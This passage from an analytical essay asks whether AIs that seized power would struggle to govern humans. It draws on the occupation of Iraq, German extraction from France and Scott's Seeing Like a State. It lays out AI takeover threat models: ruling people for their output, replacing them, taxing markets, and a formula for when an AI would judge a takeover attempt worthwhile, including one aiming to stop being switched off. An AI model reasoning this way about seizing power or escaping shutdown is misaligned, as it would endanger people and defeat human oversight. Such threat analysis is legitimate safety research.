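She also expects a period in which it is unclear whether AIs still need people. Robots would do most of the work with help from a few humans, and it would be unclear how hard those humans were to replace. Even the AIs might not know, because running a chip factory without staff for a year wouldn't show whether they could replace a part that fails every ten years.

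## Whether planning fails only after victory

If AIs still needed people after winning, they would have to govern them, and one view is that the AIs would start to have trouble with planning only then. On this view, a central planner can plan a conquest because a conquest has a single aim and an end, and the planner faces the knowledge problem only when it has to govern.

### Three weeks and eight years

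The American war in Iraq is the best recent case for this claim. The invasion began on 20 March 2003 with fewer than 200,000 coalition troops, and Baghdad fell on 9 April. About 140 American troops had died by 1 May, when President Bush announced the end of major combat. The United States then occupied Iraq and fought insurgents until it withdrew in December 2011. By then almost 4,500 American troops had died, about 97% of them after Bush's announcement, and the Iraq Body Count project had documented more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths.

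At least one general had expected the occupation of Iraq to be hard. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein, 2004) recounts that Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told the Senate a month before the invasion that an occupation would need several hundred thousand troops. Two days later Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, said it wasn't logical that it would take as many forces after the conflict "as it would to win the war".

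More troops might have helped in Iraq, but troop numbers alone don't explain the failure there. The United States occupied Japan in 1945 with an initial force of 450,000 for about 72 million people, or roughly six soldiers per thousand, and met hardly any resistance. In Iraq it usually had around 150,000 for about 25 million people, which is about the same ratio.

Some of the trouble in Iraq does look like a knowledge problem. In May 2003 the occupation authority barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public jobs and dissolved the army. Party rank must have seemed a reasonable measure of loyalty to Saddam, but many engineers, doctors and teachers had joined to get ahead at work. Their colleagues could have told the Americans which of them were dangerous and which kept the water running. Dissolving the army put several hundred thousand men with military training out of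 work.

Edelstein's data suggest that Iraq was not unusual. He examined 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars, leaving out Iraq because it was still under way. He judged 7 successes, 4 mixed and 13 failures. Six of the successes date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. Edelstein (2011) extends the study to 26 cases and still finds more failures than successes.

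These figures support the claim less than they seem to. A list of occupations leaves out failed invasions, so it can't show that conquering a country is easier than ruling it. The invasion of Iraq was easier than most because the Iraqi army had never recovered from the 1991 Gulf War, but it still did not go entirely to plan. A week in, General William Wallace, who commanded the US Army's main force, told reporters that the enemy was different from the one his staff had war-gamed against.

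Edelstein also judged occupations by a standard that might not apply to an AI. He defined an occupier as a power that intends to leave, and he counted an occupation as a success if its gains in security outlasted the occupier's departure and justified the cost. He excluded the German occupation of France because Germany meant to stay. An AI that never planned to leave would not need to build a friendly government that could survive without it.

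He also doesn't blame most failures on ignorance. He argues that occupations usually need years to work, but the longer they last, the more people resent them and the more impatient the occupier becomes. They do better when people want help with rebuilding, fear the same outside enemy as the occupier, and believe the occupier will leave. Occupations succeeded in 5 of 7 cases where people wanted help with rebuilding and failed in 11 of 13 where they didn't need it. A planner could know all this and still be unable to make people welcome foreign soldiers.

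### What Germany took from France

Conquerors who cared less about being welcome have done much better. Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) examined the German occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. Liberman found that ruthless invaders could exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate, although many scholars had expected nationalism to bog down invaders in any modern country. Industrial development even helped the invaders, because it gave them more to take and more ways to coerce.

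He estimated that an unwilling vassal is worth about half as much as a committed ally, according to *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), a critical review of the book in Times Higher Education. If so, conquering a neighbour with an equally large economy would add about half as much strength to a country as a willing alliance with that neighbour.

France supplied the most income of any country in occupied western Europe, about half of what Germany extracted there, according to Liberman's figures, cited in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006). The Netherlands, Belgium and Norway, however, gave up larger shares of their own income. White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* sets out what France paid each year.

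| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French output |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Germany's occupation of France began partway through 1940 and ended partway through 1944. After adjusting for inflation, France's payments to Germany add up to 111% of French output in 1939, or 147% including the goods the Germans looted. The reparations Germany resented after the First World War came to about 83% of a year's German output, and it never paid them in full.

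Germany did not have to plan the French economy to get this. At the armistice, it ordered the French government to credit 400 million francs a day to a German account at the Banque de France. It also set an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by at least half, which made everything in France cheap for German buyers. German officials then bought trucks, aircraft and food from French firms, while the Vichy government decided how to divide the bill between taxes, borrowing and printing money. Occhino and colleagues quote a French finance inspector as writing that the Germans always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". French officials and police did most of the administration, so Germany needed few troops.

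According to Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War*, foreign funds covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany.

The Germans still ran into limits. At first they couldn't find enough goods to spend their francs on. The French economy shrank, and the official adult ration fell from about 2,500 calories a day to 1,200 at its lowest. The black market may have reached 15 to 20% of output. In the Netherlands, farmers hid 20 to 25% of what they produced. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that economists concluded the French payments were probably the most a victor can extract "when a state is left intact".

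In the Times Higher Education review, the historian Alex Danchev objected that conquest had not paid, because it provoked a coalition that destroyed Germany. Liberman accepted that this happens, but he thought resistance inside the occupied countries would not have ended German rule. If the German army had stayed loyal and the Allies had never come, he wrote, "occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis today". An AI that had beaten every government would face no outside coalition.

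I would be less confident than Liberman about "still", and four years is a short test.

The French cooperated partly because they expected Germany to win the war and dominate Europe, and many changed their minds when that looked less likely. Much of what Germany took came from running down stocks and living standards, which nobody can do indefinitely.

The contrast with Iraq comes largely from what each conqueror wanted. The Americans wanted a stable, friendly Iraq that could govern itself, so they needed millions of people to agree to a new political order. Because the Germans wanted trucks, they kept the officials who knew how to get them.

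### What rulers simplify

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described how a ruler can take a great deal from a society while damaging whatever produces it. A society is hard to tax or command when every village has its own measures, land customs and names, so rulers impose standard measures, maps and surnames. These let distant officials see the few things they care about.

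Scott's opening example is forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, because they could easily count, cut and sell it. The first crop grew very well, partly because the old forest had built up the soil. The second did much worse, and in some places timber yields fell by 20 to 30%. The foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and insects, which had no value in their accounts but had kept the soil healthy. Because trees grow slowly, the foresters took most of a century to discover the damage.

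People at work also rely on knowledge that isn't in any rulebook. Scott notes that Parisian taxi drivers could bring traffic to a halt by obeying every rule of the road. A conqueror whose subjects did only what it ordered might get very little from them.

Soviet collective farming complicates the lesson. After 1929, officials forced about 25 million peasant households into some 250,000 collective farms. Harvests fell, peasants slaughtered their animals, and millions of people starved. But the state could find and seize grain much more easily, and Scott argues that the farms succeeded as a means of control. When the Germans occupied Ukraine in 1941, they kept most of the collective farms because the farms made it easier for them to seize grain too.

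Scott thought such schemes did most harm when rulers had great confidence in their designs, the power to impose them, and a society too weak to resist. After an AI takeover, people would be too weak to resist. Whether the damage mattered to the AIs would depend on how much they needed what they had damaged.

### Ruling before winning

Germany had to govern France as part of fighting the war. It beat France in June 1940 but was still fighting Britain, and it soon needed French factories to supply its war against the Soviet Union. The claim that planning fails only after victory depends on there being a point when fighting stops and governing starts, and Germany never reached one.

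AIs could be in the same position if they controlled one region while people elsewhere fought on. Suppose the AIs need 30 units of supplies to keep fighting, and resistance and confusion cut the region's output from 100 units to 60. If the AIs can find and take only 40% of the 60, they get 24. Being 6 units short could make them lose the war, though in peacetime they could manage with 24 and rebuild.

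The knowledge problem could also arise during the fighting, as it did in the 2026 war on Iran, when the result depended on how a whole population would respond. So the claim that planning fails only after victory holds only for a takeover quick enough that the AIs never have to run anything while people can still defeat them.

### Whose wants count

The claim may also be wrong about what happens after victory, because some victors might never face much of the knowledge problem. Hayek asked how a society can best use its resources for ends whose importance only its members know. Soviet planners failed by that standard when the shops ran out of shoes, but a ruler that does not care whether people have shoes cannot fail in this way.

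How much a victorious AI would have to know depends on what it did with people. If it were indifferent to them, it would not need to learn what they want, but it would still need to learn about mines, machines and materials. For example, it would have to choose between using copper for transformers and for robots, and find out which of its mines was about to flood.

An AI might rule people for their output, as Germany did. It would then need to know what they could produce, how much they were hiding and what would keep them working. It could ignore most of their wants, but if it paid them it would have to keep some shops stocked, because workers who can't buy anything with their wages have little reason to earn more. If it used force, it would need to check their work. That is fairly easy for shovelling coal but much harder for maintaining a chip factory, where a careless or hostile engineer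 can ruin a month's output without anyone seeing how. Prisoners forced to build V-2 rockets for Germany sabotaged some of them, even though the guards hanged those they suspected.

The AI might instead replace people. It would then not need to know what they want, but it would have to run the entire self-sufficient economy that machines would need, without the unwritten knowledge of the people it had killed. An AI that simplified its supply chain too early could end up like the Prussian foresters, whose good first crop depended on things they did not know they were using up.

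The third possibility is that the AIs would leave human markets running, with people still setting prices, while they collected a tax in electricity or chips and watched for threats. This requires the least economic knowledge, but it may also bring in less. Germany left Denmark's government in place for much of the Second World War, and Scherner and White report that it obtained only about a tenth of Danish industrial output.

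Watching for threats would be the hard part. An occupier collecting food can tolerate Dutch farmers who hide a quarter of their produce, since it still gets much of the rest, but an AI that missed a quarter of the secret weapons projects might not survive. Giving people more freedom to trade and experiment would also give them more places to hide such projects. Edelstein found that only one of seven occupations with purely security aims achieved lasting success, while nine of the seventeen more ambitious ones had full or mixed success. The sample is small, but nothing in it suggests that light supervision is easier.

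An AI that sincerely wanted to give people good lives after seizing power would need the most knowledge. It would have to learn what billions of people wanted, or let them decide for themselves.

### Whether AI changes the limits

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to loosen the limits on planning that the argument so far treats as fixed, first by making local knowledge transferable. AI reads old records, learns skills from the traces that experts leave, and finds patterns that no person could find. Software already did some of this in the 1980s, when headquarters at the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used it to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples.

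Their second argument concerns how much a centre can process once it has the data. They extend their model from two local managers to any number, N, and suppose that headquarters can handle only K of the managers' assets at a time. As before, λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on effort, and α is the share of the ordinary return that a manager could earn alone. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more whenever

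λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)).

Suppose the managers of 100 cafes could each earn half the ordinary return alone. If headquarters can handle only 10 cafes, joint direction must multiply the return by about 15 before central ownership is sure to win. The required factor falls to about 3 if headquarters can handle 50 cafes, and to about 1.5 if it can handle all 100. In this model, a centre that processes more information needs a much smaller gain from coordination to justify taking control.

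As in Polanyi's argument, the gain disappears if the number of things to manage grows as fast as the centre's capacity. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that machines would themselves create more contingencies to manage. They also expect people to keep some advantage in rare situations with little data, and they think human preferences may always be hard to learn perfectly. Their model doesn't account for people under occupation, who have good reasons to falsify the data, whereas customers rarely mind a shop knowing what they like.

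They concede that local decisions may have the advantage in turbulent periods, when quick reactions to local information are especially valuable, and give drones in combat as an example. If that is right, AI would make central direction easier in a settled economy than in a war. Planning would then be more likely to fail before victory than after it, the reverse of the original claim.

In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) responds to the broader idea that AI makes central planning workable. He accepts that AI could solve a planning problem if it were only a matter of calculation. But he distinguishes information, which AI collects very well, from knowledge that is created only when people act, such as knowledge of the demand for the Walkman. He also argues that planning inside a firm works because markets outside it supply prices, which a planner for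 the whole economy would not have.

This is a good reply to the idea of a machine that computes the right plan from old data, but it is weaker against AIs that can run trials. When Davidson wrote, he could class all existing AI as narrow, meaning built for a specific task, and that describes today's agents poorly. AIs could also trade with one another and produce their own prices. Mises doubted that officials could imitate a market, because they would be risking capital they did not own, but AI copies that shared an aim might not have that problem.

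The reply also matters less for a victor with no interest in human wants. Much of the knowledge markets produce is about what people will buy, and a ruler that had replaced people would not need it. A ruler that lived off human labour would need some of it, and the easiest way to get it would be to leave the markets alone.

### Expecting trouble

Difficulties after victory could protect people beforehand if the AIs saw them coming. The rule for coup plotters, which weighs the gain from success, G, against the loss from failure, L, can include this. If ruling is so hard that they would keep only a fraction h of the gain, the threshold for acting rises to

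L / (hG + L).

If G and L are equal, a plotter who expects to keep half the gain needs a 67% chance of success instead of 50%, and one who expects to keep a tenth needs 91%.

A bargain would raise the threshold further. If people offered the AI something worth B to leave them in control, it would need a chance of success above (L + B) / (hG + L) to prefer a takeover attempt. With G and L both at 10, h at one half and B at 2, the threshold is 80%. Such a deal might be hard to reach, because each side would have to trust the other to keep its word.

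The effect would depend on what the AI wanted. An AI that needed a flourishing human economy would lose a lot by governing badly, and might never attempt a takeover. An AI that only wanted to stop anyone from being able to switch it off would get most of what it wanted from victory itself, so h would be close to 1. The prospect of a miserable, unproductive world would hardly deter it.

An AI that expected people to be hard to rule might delay a takeover until machines could do human work. The delay would give people time to find and correct the AI's aims. If they failed, the eventual attempt could be deadlier than an early one, because the AI might no longer have a reason to keep people alive.

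A forecast of trouble after a takeover would deter an AI only if the AI took it seriously. Rumsfeld heard Shinseki's estimate before the invasion of Iraq and dismissed it. AIs may be better at weighing unwelcome advice, but none will have governed a conquered world before, and they would have to learn from a few dozen occupations by humans, most of whom intended to leave.
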